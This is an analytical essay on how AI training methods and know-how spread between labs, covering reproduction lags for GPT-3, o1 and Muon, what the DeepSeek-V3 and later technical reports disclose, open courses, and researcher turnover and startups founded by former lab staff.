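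Success in a small contest was limited evidence that a method would help large models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that a method that improves small models may lose its advantage in large ones. Few people outside large companies can afford to test this, but Moonshot could. In February 2025 it reported training a model with 16 billion parameters, and found that Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW for the same performance. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) lists 28 authors for Moonshot's paper, so at least that many people knew something about the method four months after it first appeared.

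There were still doubts about using Muon on larger models. *Dion* (April 2025) estimated that Muon would add about 24 seconds to each of roughly a million training steps for the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. That would total nine months unless engineers found a better way to share the work among processors. In July, nine months after Muon was used in a hobbyists' contest, Moonshot released Kimi K2, one of the largest open-weight models, with a trillion parameters. Moonshot had trained it with a modified version of Muon called MuonClip. Kimi K2 divides its parameters among many small sub-networks, so its individual matrices are much smaller than Llama's and take less computation to process.

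By late 2026, engineers had also published ways of dividing the work among processors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes giving each matrix to one processor, which collects the pieces, does the calculation and sends the results back. To keep the load even, a scheduler first assigns the matrices that need the most computation. This roughly halved the time the optimizer took at each step. The leading American labs say little about their optimizers, so outsiders can't tell whether or when they adopted Muon.

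### AlphaFold 2 and an older survey

Academics have also come close to reproducing a leading lab's result without knowing its full method. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international contest in November 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2's design only in outline. The team knew that it used attention, a mechanism central to language models, and knew something about how one part of the network handled three-dimensional structure. It did not know the exact architecture or the training techniques, which DeepMind published in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute,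 which might explain some of the difference.

These times are not unusual for industry. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey that asked 100 American firms how long it took their rivals to learn about new technology. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Processes tended to leak more slowly than products, and training a model is a process. Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, but they may need much longer to use it.

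The AI cases look like this side by side. Each lag starts from the first public sign of the method or result.

| Method or result | First public sign | Follower | Follower's date | Lag | What the follower had to work from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at GPT-3's scale | May 2020 | DeepMind, Gopher | December 2020 (public a year later) | 7 months | OpenAI's paper; its own engineers and chips |
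| Pre-training at GPT-3's scale | May 2020 | Meta, OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 months | OpenAI's paper; open-source software; newer chips |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | Academic team, RoseTTAFold | July 2021 | About 7 months | An outline of the design |
| Reasoning training | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 days | OpenAI's post and model; its own GRPO |
| Reasoning training | 12 September 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ | 27 November 2024 | 76 days | OpenAI's post and model; otherwise unknown |
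| Reasoning training | 12 September 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 days | OpenAI's post and model; otherwise unknown |
| Reasoning training | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek, R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | As for R1-Lite-Preview |
| Reasoning training | 12 September 2024 | Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | About 4 months | OpenAI's post and model; otherwise unknown |
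| Muon | October 2024 | Moonshot, 16-billion-parameter model | February 2025 | 4 months | Public code |
| Muon | October 2024 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 9 months | Public code; its own earlier tests |

### The four-minute mile

According to Epoch AI, after one lab makes a breakthrough, the others realise that they can do it too and put their effort into it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes on 6 May 1954, and John Landy ran the second 46 days later. People often tell the story to show that the barrier was in runners' minds.

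The release dates of reasoning models suggest that a demonstration spurred rivals in a way that ambition and rumour had not. Three companies released a reasoning model within a hundred days of o1-preview, when OpenAI had published only a general description and some charts. Rivals already knew of the goal. Introducing its interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital called the combination of language models with deep reinforcement learning "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". The press had also carried rumours about OpenAI's project for ten months. Yet no rival released a comparable model until people could use OpenAI's and see the scores.

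Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier work on how performance improves with scale, nobody else would have discovered either one for another six months (90% interval: one to 18 months). Six months is a substantial part of DeepMind's seven-month lag, but the estimate is based more on judgement than on data.

Landy may not have needed much encouragement, because he had already run several mile races in about 4 minutes and 2 seconds before Bannister broke the barrier. DeepSeek was in a similar position in September 2024. It had introduced GRPO seven months earlier and had a large pre-trained model on the way. Some of the followers might have released reasoning models around the same time even without o1. The dates alone are not enough to separate the effect of o1's demonstration from the effect of several labs working on similar ideas.

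They do show that the news helped some developers much more than others. University groups had also seen o1, but their reproductions multiplied only after DeepSeek published its method and gave them a model to imitate. EleutherAI knew from GPT-3's paper that scale worked and still could not match it. The news was not enough for Collins's British laser builders either. The news greatly speeds up the work of a lab that already has the skill and the chips.

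This is a problem for a registry that lists only people who have used a particular method. In September 2024, such a list for reasoning training would have held mostly OpenAI employees. It would have left out the DeepSeek researchers who had worked with GRPO, although DeepSeek made a reasoning model public about ten weeks later. A registry of everyone with experience of large-scale training would have included them, but it would have been much longer.

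### Secrets that never got out

The table includes only methods that spread, because outsiders can date a method's arrival at a second lab only if they know that the method exists and that the second lab has it. A technique that OpenAI or Google has kept secret for three years would not appear in it. This selection bias makes the lags look shorter than they would in a complete list. For example, if a lab has ten secrets, five might leak after six months while the other five never do. Someone who collected the known cases would find an average lag of six months and might conclude that secrets do not last, although half of them never leaked.

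Nobody outside the leading labs knows how many such methods there are. If the reports about Q* were right, OpenAI kept a working form of reasoning training secret for most of a year, and outsiders learned this only because it eventually released the model. It may have other methods that a product would not reveal, such as ways of choosing data or of predicting from small experiments how a large run will go. Mansfield's survey suffers less from this problem because he asked firms about their innovations in general instead of collecting known leaks, though a firm does not always notice when a rival has learned something.

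The table is also biased towards famous results. GPT-3 and o1 were among the most widely discussed AI results of their years, and many well-funded rivals set out to match them. An obscure improvement that saves a few per cent of compute attracts no such effort, so it could stay in one lab for longer.

Public dates can also overstate the lag, because labs can reproduce a method without telling anyone. Anthropic may have done so in two weeks, and DeepMind did so with Gopher, which it kept quiet about for a year. For methods that everyone could see were valuable, the table's figures are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on how long the fastest follower needed after the announcement. The table gives no estimate for methods that no outsider has heard of.

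## Technical reports, open code and courses

Developers publish much of their training know-how. Most open-weight models come with a technical report describing how the developer built them. The most detailed reports explain the model's design and settings closely enough for rivals to copy whole parts. Some developers also release their code or data, and teachers turn this material into courses.

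### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

DeepSeek issued the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) in December 2024, a month before R1. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives its training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

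The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released five months before DeepSeek released V3, took more than ten times as much compute to train as V3, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better on most benchmarks. In its technical report, DeepSeek explained much of how it achieved this.

V3 uses few of its parameters at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. All but the first three of its 61 layers contain 256 small sub-networks called experts, plus one that handles every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. This lets the model hold far more knowledge than one that uses all of its parameters to do the same amount of calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, estimates that the mixture-of-experts design cuts training compute by a factor of two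 or three, though its author has never trained a language model.

Routers tend to overuse some experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. The usual remedy was to penalize the model for imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. Suppose a token needs one more expert, and an overloaded expert scores 0.520 while a neglected one scores 0.519. After one adjustment their totals are 0.519 and 0.520, so the neglected expert gets the token. The model still uses the original scores to weight the chosen experts' outputs.

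DeepSeek also published its evidence that this works. It trained two versions of a model with 229 billion parameters, one with the penalty and one with the biases. The version with the biases scored 39.6% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 37.2% for the other. It also scored higher on most other benchmarks, but about a point lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

V3 also saves memory when it generates text. The model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, and to avoid repeating calculations it stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. V3 has 128 attention heads, which process the earlier tokens in parallel, and each would normally store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. That makes 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 instead stores a compressed set of 512 numbers, from which it can reconstruct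 the keys and values, and 64 more that carry information about the token's position. The total is 576, or 57 times fewer.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values. Engineers normally rescale a whole table of numbers so that its largest entry fits, but then a single huge entry squeezes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek gave a separate scale to every group of 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and to every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an extreme value affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

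Its engineers also noticed that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2%. They fixed it by moving the running total to more precise arithmetic after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Reading about the chip's limitation could save an outsider weeks of work to find it.

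The cluster had 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, eight to a machine. Links inside a machine carry 160 gigabytes a second, compared with only 50 for links between machines. A token's eight experts can be on different machines, so the chips could easily have spent as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines. It also designed a schedule, DualPipe, in which the chips send the data for one batch while calculating on another. The report even gives the number of processing units on each chip that handle communication, 20 out of 132.

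Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on this cluster, so pre-training took about 54 days. The later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the well-known figure of $5.576 million. As DeepSeek points out, this excludes earlier research and experiments. It is roughly what the run would cost someone who already knew exactly what to do, and a reader of the report is closer to that position than DeepSeek was when it began.

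The report is much vaguer about data. DeepSeek increased the proportion of mathematics and code and added more languages, but the report doesn't give the proportions or list the sources. DeepSeek also didn't publish its whole training system, although in February 2025 it released the code for DualPipe and several other components.

Rivals have used the report. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which came out seven months later, has a similar design with more experts. In November 2026 the American company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on its first open-weight model, Beam, whose expert layers largely follow DeepSeek's design. Reflection starts by adjusting the biases by 0.001, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek switched the adjustment off for the last 500 billion tokens, but Reflection reduces it gradually to zero and found that this made the routing much more stable. Beam's 23.4 billion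 active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, the same as V3.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known example of a lab withholding training details. OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, which showed rivals that such predictions were possible but not how to make them.

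Later reports on open-weight models give much more away.

| Model | Architecture | Data mixture | Post-training | Failed experiments | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Withheld | Withheld | Outline | None | Withheld |
| Llama 3 (July 2024) | Full | Broad shares | Detailed | A few rejected options | Number of chips, record of breakdowns |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Full | Categories, no shares | Detailed | An unstable 8-bit scheme | Number of chips, layout, cost |
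| Qwen3 (May 2025) | Full | Categories, no shares | Stages described | Some scores that fell in later stages | Little |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Full | Categories, no shares | Detailed | Instability with plain Muon | Type of chip |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Full, with code | The data itself | Data and code | Comparisons, intermediate checkpoints | Code |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Full | Categories, no shares | Detailed | Loss spikes and their remedies | Software methods |
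| Beam (November 2026) | Full | Exact shares | Detailed | Several rejected designs | Number of chips, efficiency |
| K2-Horizon (November 2026) | Full, with code | The data itself | Data pipelines and code | Several | Code and training logs |

Developers who release a model for download have little choice but to disclose its architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. They differ most in how much they disclose about training data. A list of sources can invite copyright claims, and a good data set is hard to work out from the finished model, so a developer has reasons to keep it private. Meta gave only rough shares for Llama 3: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

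Reflection is more exact, reporting that Beam's training text was 35% English web pages, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics, and 5% web pages in other languages, and that each piece of code was used 2.3 times on average. It also warns that common web-text filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical material it kept. But Reflection extracted the text from the pages with its own unpublished software, so a rival that knows what mixture to aim for still has to build its own extraction tool.

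Reports of what failed can save a rival more time than reports of what worked, because the rival can skip the failed experiments. DeepSeek's R1 report described two approaches the company had abandoned, including the kind of search that many outsiders had suspected was behind o1. Reflection found two alternative attention designs less effective than the one it chose. *K2-Horizon* reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made the smallest model's answers lose their variety, so the developers alternated between mathematics and coding. Outsiders can't tell how many other failures a developer has left out.

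Infrastructure matters more as clusters grow. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. Reflection used 6,144 newer chips for just under four weeks, and even during steady training they did useful calculation at only 21% of their theoretical peak rate. A newcomer who gets a similar figure at least knows it is not unusual.

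A few organisations publish almost everything. The K2-Horizon release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 16 billion parameters, trained entirely on AMD chips. Its developers released the weights, settings, data mixtures and code. Such complete releases no longer come only with weak models. The largest K2-Horizon model ranked first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks in its developers' comparison with four open-weight models of about the same date, though it did less well on expert-level science.

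### Courses and playbooks

Technical reports are of little use to people who have never trained a network, but courses can teach them how. Stanford's CS336, "Language Modeling from Scratch", first ran in spring 2024, and anyone can watch the spring 2025 lectures and download that year's assignments. Students write their own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), network and optimizer. They also speed up attention on a graphics chip, divide training among several chips, predict how larger models will perform, and filter raw web pages. In the last assignment, they train an existing open-weight model to reason.

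The models that students train from scratch have tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. A run takes an hour or two on one chip and costs a few dollars at rental prices. Students learn every main step of training at this scale, and the material is recent. The reasoning assignment uses GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced about 15 months earlier and which became well known only that January, with R1. A lecture in the same term covered V3's mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention, about four months after DeepSeek described them together in the V3 report.

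Hugging Face publishes training guides for working engineers. Its *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, from February 2025, explains how to divide training among many chips and draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips. Its later *Smol Training Playbook* covers the decisions made before and during a training run. The playbooks give students experimental results that few of them could afford to produce without a company's cluster.

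Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released nanochat in October 2025. It is a complete chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code, from the tokenizer to the web page where users type. A later version matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Karpathy's figures for the training cost, which were $73 for three hours on eight H100 chips, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years.

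The essay's author guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, better learning algorithms for five, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for eight, for a combined factor of 600. If that is roughly right, most of the saving came from know-how and data that others had published. Nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a free collection of educational web pages from Hugging Face, and uses the Muon optimizer, which was then a year old.

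Courses teach the method and some of the judgement a frontier engineer needs, but they can't provide practice at full scale. The $73 run takes 24 chip-hours, while DeepSeek needed about 116,000 times as many for V3, on similar chips. A student with one machine never has to keep thousands of chips running when something breaks every three hours, or sees a loss spike that appears only in very large models.

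Courses reach a lot of people. Karpathy's 2023 video on building a small language model has had millions of views. It's unclear how many viewers did the work, but if only one in a thousand did, thousands of people have trained a small language model after watching it. A government could hardly keep a list of everyone with this level of skill, so a registry would have to set its threshold by the size of the training runs people have worked on.

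### The diffusion cascade

Each published tool, data set or small model makes the next reproduction easier, a process known as a diffusion cascade. It can continue even if the leading lab discloses nothing more, as long as followers keep publishing.

Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience, an international research project, all built their reproductions of GPT-3 on Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models. Nvidia published it in September 2019 and by 2021 had extended it to much larger models. One of EleutherAI's main developers found the code frustrating to adapt but very fast. The groups still needed chips, which EleutherAI got free from CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware.

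Mixture-of-experts models have a similar history. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) treats Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, as a milestone even though its routing method was not new. Mixtral had eight large experts in each layer and used two for each token. It showed that people outside the largest labs could train, adapt, run and reproduce such a model. DeepSeek developed a version with many small experts and used it in V3. By 2026, this design was common among open-weight developers.

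*K2-Horizon* takes the number of layers, the width and the attention layout of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3, and the mixture-of-experts design of its two largest from DeepSeek. It also publishes its data pipelines, which it describes as the part that open releases most rarely disclose. Other teams can now start from about 10 trillion synthetic tokens without paying to generate them.

Post-training methods now spread through technical reports too. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combining them into a single model. That model writes its own answers and learns to make them more like what the specialists would have written. By November 2026, the reports on Kimi K3, Instella-MoE, Beam and the smallest K2-Horizon model had also described versions of this method. Earlier papers had already set out the basic technique,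 and the dates don't show who learned it from whom. But any team can now compare several accounts of it.

A leading lab's secrecy therefore protects a method mainly until the first follower publishes, as DeepSeek did with R1. But followers can pass on only what they have discovered for themselves or what a leading lab has let out.

### Labs that publish less

Some leading labs have become more careful about what they publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In 2017 Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing it now.

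Followers now take about six months to match a leading model, so the six-month embargo could keep a method private for most of the time in which it gives an advantage. It would not stop a rival from finding the method independently, or a researcher from taking it to another employer.

It is less clear that developers of open-weight models are disclosing less. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 looked like an example of this. The announcement (Kimi, 2026) gave the model's total size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but left training details for a later technical report. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the active parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

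Moonshot then published the report. According to arxiviq's summary, *Kimi K3*, the model has 104 billion active parameters and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. The summary also describes a new way of balancing the experts and an experiment in which training became unstable when Moonshot started from a ready-made component for reading images. Moonshot also released some of its training software. A count of disclosures on launch day would have treated the delayed report as withheld.

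DeepSeek has not become noticeably more secretive about its methods either. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the learning rates, batch sizes and expert settings much as the V3 report did, and is about as vague on data. Reflection, a newcomer, disclosed more about its data mixture than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. These examples can't settle whether developers are becoming more secretive, because they leave out any developer that publishes no report.

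Disclosure falls much further when a company stops releasing weights. Meta's report on Llama 3 was one of the most detailed of its time, but its 2026 model, Muse Spark, was closed. When outsiders can't download a model, the developer no longer has to explain even its architecture. If more open-weight developers follow Meta, there will be less published know-how to spread to other labs.

### What a written recipe leaves out

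Someone who follows a published recipe may still fail, for the same reason that Collins's laser builders did. DeepSeek's own experience supports this objection. It stated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that it never had to return to an earlier point in training. V4 kept the basic expert design with more than twice as many parameters, and returning to an earlier point did not cure the instability in its training. DeepSeek had also changed the optimizer and the attention, so size may not have been the only cause. But if DeepSeek ran into new trouble when it extended its own recipe, a reader with no experience should expect worse.

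The remedies for that trouble are now public too. One is capping extreme values, which DeepSeek credits to a 2025 OpenAI publication, so in this case even a leading lab's technique reached a rival in writing. The other, choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, makes each step take about 20% longer, so DeepSeek's system turns it on only after a spike and turns it off again later. Collins's scientists often had to get practical details like this by telephone.

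Reports have also begun to record how engineers decide what to believe. Reflection tests every proposed change to Beam's recipe on a series of models with between 300 million and 6 billion active parameters. It first fits a curve to the existing recipe, L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants. It then works out how much compute the existing recipe would have needed to reach the loss that the changed recipe reached:

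compute efficiency = compute needed by the existing recipe / compute used by the changed recipe

If the existing recipe would need 110 units to match what the changed one did with 100, the ratio is 1.1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that changes of less than 5% may be noise, and that tests on models with fewer than half a billion active parameters are not very informative. The small models must also repeat their data about as often as the final model will, or a change that works only with fresh text will look better than it is. Without this advice, a beginner could easily waste months by getting any of these wrong.

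Teams with these resources still need people who have trained large models before, because each increase in size can bring faults that nobody has yet described. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, so Beam does not clearly show how far a team could get with the reports alone.

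## Staff who change labs or found new ones

Engineers who change employers take with them much of what technical reports leave out. How much this helps the new employer depends on its other resources. Meta, which already had plenty of chips, hired well-known researchers in 2025 and had a model near the top of the rankings the following year. Thinking Machines, a new company with many former OpenAI staff, took 17 months to release its first model, which was well behind the best.

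### What a departing researcher knows

A researcher who leaves a lab knows which ideas worked there, which ones failed, and how the lab ran a large training project. Suppose a lab tests 20 changes to its training recipe, each test takes a week, and only two of the changes help. A rival that reads about those two can copy them, but may then spend 18 weeks testing the ones that failed. A new colleague who remembers the results can help the rival skip those tests.

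Experience of running the training process, much of it tacit, is harder to quantify. It includes knowing how far to trust a result from a small model and when to give up on a run that is going badly.

An AI safety researcher who works outside the leading labs, but often talks to people inside them, has tried to estimate how useful a lab's private information is. In 2026, access to one company's private information seemed about as useful as knowing what well-connected outsiders would know 2.5 months later, including rumours. Lab employees the researcher asked typically gave similar answers.

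That estimate concerned how useful the information would be for making AI safe, so it could be different for someone building a rival model. The researcher thought algorithms and network designs were the least important of the labs' secrets, partly because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. But distillation may make followers' methods look closer to the leading labs' than they are. The estimate also covers information but not skill, and someone who could read everything inside a lab would probably still learn less than someone who ran experiments there.

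An average also doesn't show that a few secrets are very valuable. If the press reports about Q* were right, anyone who left OpenAI's reasoning project at the start of 2024 knew the approach was promising roughly eight months before the public did.

Some labs try to make leavers wait until their information is out of date. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months and pays their salaries while they wait (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). If private information gives only a few months' head start, most of it will be out of date after a year, though the researcher will have lost little skill. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses against most employees, so labs there have to rely on money. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and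 additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop people joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist.

### How often people move

The leading labs lose between a fifth and just over a third of their new staff within two years. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

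These percentages include lawyers and sales staff, so the figures for researchers alone could be higher or lower. Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately. People also write their own profiles and may get dates wrong or leave them out. The data cover 2023 and 2024, before the biggest pay offers, so turnover among researchers may have risen since.

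Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire thinks this is partly because Anthropic was new and fashionable, while DeepMind had many long-serving staff who were ready for a change.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures, which cover only technical staff. They come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

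A lab can have a high ratio of hires to departures even if many people leave. A lab with 1,000 researchers that hires 220 and loses 10 has a ratio of 22 to 1, and so does a lab of the same size that hires 2,200 and loses 100. The second lab loses staff ten times as fast. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because the company has grown quickly.

Most people who leave DeepMind go to its closest rivals. In the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those moves spread know-how only among the leading labs. The other 40% of leavers matter more for spreading it to new developers, although some of them may have gone to universities or to jobs unrelated to training large models.

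Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people leaving DeepMind specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of those joining. DeepMind was probably still gaining such specialists in number, though Nolan describes these figures as a net loss in the field. It was hiring about two people for every one who left, so it would lose about 19 specialists in 100 departures and gain about 31 in 200 arrivals. The specialists leaving may have been more experienced than those joining.

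Tom Hurd, founder of Zeki, points out that DeepMind's recruitment weakened at the same time as it tightened its publication rules. Researchers who want to publish may have decided to work elsewhere. If so, a policy meant to keep know-how inside DeepMind led researchers to take some of it elsewhere. The timing doesn't prove this, and current and former staff also blamed low morale and richer offers from rivals.

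### Do senior researchers leave sooner?

Researchers who write famous papers seem to leave at about the same rate as other staff. Zeki counted 29 authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper and found that 13 had left DeepMind by August 2026, five years after publication, or about 11% a year at a constant rate. By SignalFire's figure, 22% of new DeepMind staff leave within two years, or about 12% a year.

OpenAI's authors have left somewhat faster. *OpenAI's Talent Drain Is Creating Opportunities For Competitors* (Knight, 2024) reported in October 2024 that fewer than half of an early GPT model's 31 authors were still at the company. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors and came out in May 2020, so OpenAI had lost at least 15% of them a year on average. About a third of the people credited in the blog post that introduced ChatGPT had left in less than two years. Similarly, OpenAI lost a third of all new employees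 within two years.

The comparison is rough, because new employees usually leave sooner than established ones. Many of the authors had been at their labs for years, so they may have left faster than colleagues who had been there just as long. Zeki's ratios can't show whether they did, because they leave out managers and executives.

News coverage makes senior departures seem more common than they are, because journalists report the moves of well-known people while those of junior engineers go mostly unnoticed. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move. Two months later Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other prominent researchers to start Discovery Loop.

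A senior departure can transfer more know-how than an ordinary one, because colleagues often follow. Two other AlphaFold researchers joined Jumper at Anthropic soon afterwards. Hurd says that more researchers than usual are now starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". A group that has worked together brings shared habits as well as what each member knows.

A registry that recorded only employers would miss people who stay at a lab but stop doing the work that made them worth tracking. The Financial Times reported, for example, that DeepMind had moved most of AlphaFold 2's original authors to other projects in a single year, including Gemini and nuclear fusion.

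DeepSeek appears to lose fewer people. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) counts ten departures among nearly 300 research and engineering contributors to V4, or about 3%. But that count covers only people who worked on V4 and left before the list came out, while the AlphaFold 2 count covers five years. At least five important researchers had left DeepSeek since mid-2025. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* names their new employers as Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and DeepRoute.ai, all Chinese companies.

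### Companies founded by former lab staff

Former employees of the leading labs have founded several companies that train large models. Of the six in the table, only Anthropic has the strongest model in the world by a common measure.

That measure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose scale changed in 2026, so the table uses only scores on the scale current in October. Claude Opus 5.5 then led with 58, according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, and fifth place required 54. Most of the details on the three youngest companies come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives Mistral's score and places xAI in a second tier behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

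| Company | Founded | Founders came from | First model | Index score, October 2026 | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Claude, March 2023 | 58 | $124 million in first round |
| xAI | March 2023 | DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Grok, November 2023 | Second tier, according to Lambert | $20 billion in one round, January 2026 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind and Meta | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 38 | €105 million in first round |
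| Reflection AI | March 2024 | DeepMind | Beam, October 2026 | 30 | About $4.6 billion in all |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI and others | None yet | None | About $8 billion in all |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | OpenAI and others | Inkling, July 2026 | About 25 | More than $2 billion in all |

The times to a first model are hard to compare. Mistral took five months, but its first model had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Inkling. Anthropic took about two years to release Claude. Reflection took 31 months and added most of its staff late, growing from roughly 60 people in autumn 2025 to about 230 a year later.

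Anthropic started at a good time. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-3, whose final training run cost about $12 million, and its first funding round raised ten times that. A company founded in 2025, such as Thinking Machines, has to catch up with labs that have far more chips. FutureSearch's central forecast is that Thinking Machines will have 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is planning for about ten. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't show that a team with the same experience could do as well today.

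FutureSearch expects Safe Superintelligence to have a frontier model in April 2031, Reflection in October 2031 and Thinking Machines in January 2032. It defines a frontier model as one that ranks in the top five or, if the company releases nothing, that outside experts credibly judge to be as good. The intervals around these dates are very wide, running from November 2027 to July 2039 for Safe Superintelligence. The forecasts are most useful as an informed opinion that famous founders and billions of dollars will not get a company to the frontier quickly.

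Safe Superintelligence has released no model, so it is hard to judge what its people can do. Of its roughly 50 employees, only two are publicly known to have held senior posts at one of the three biggest labs, so perhaps few of them have led a frontier training run.

### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024. By the time she announced her company, Thinking Machines, the following February, she had built a team of 60, a third of them from OpenAI. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion, Silicon Valley's largest first funding round up to then. In October it released its first product, Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models.

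By then its founders had begun to leave. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with a third member of the founding team. Zoph had been away from OpenAI for about 16 months. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that at least two other researchers left the same week.

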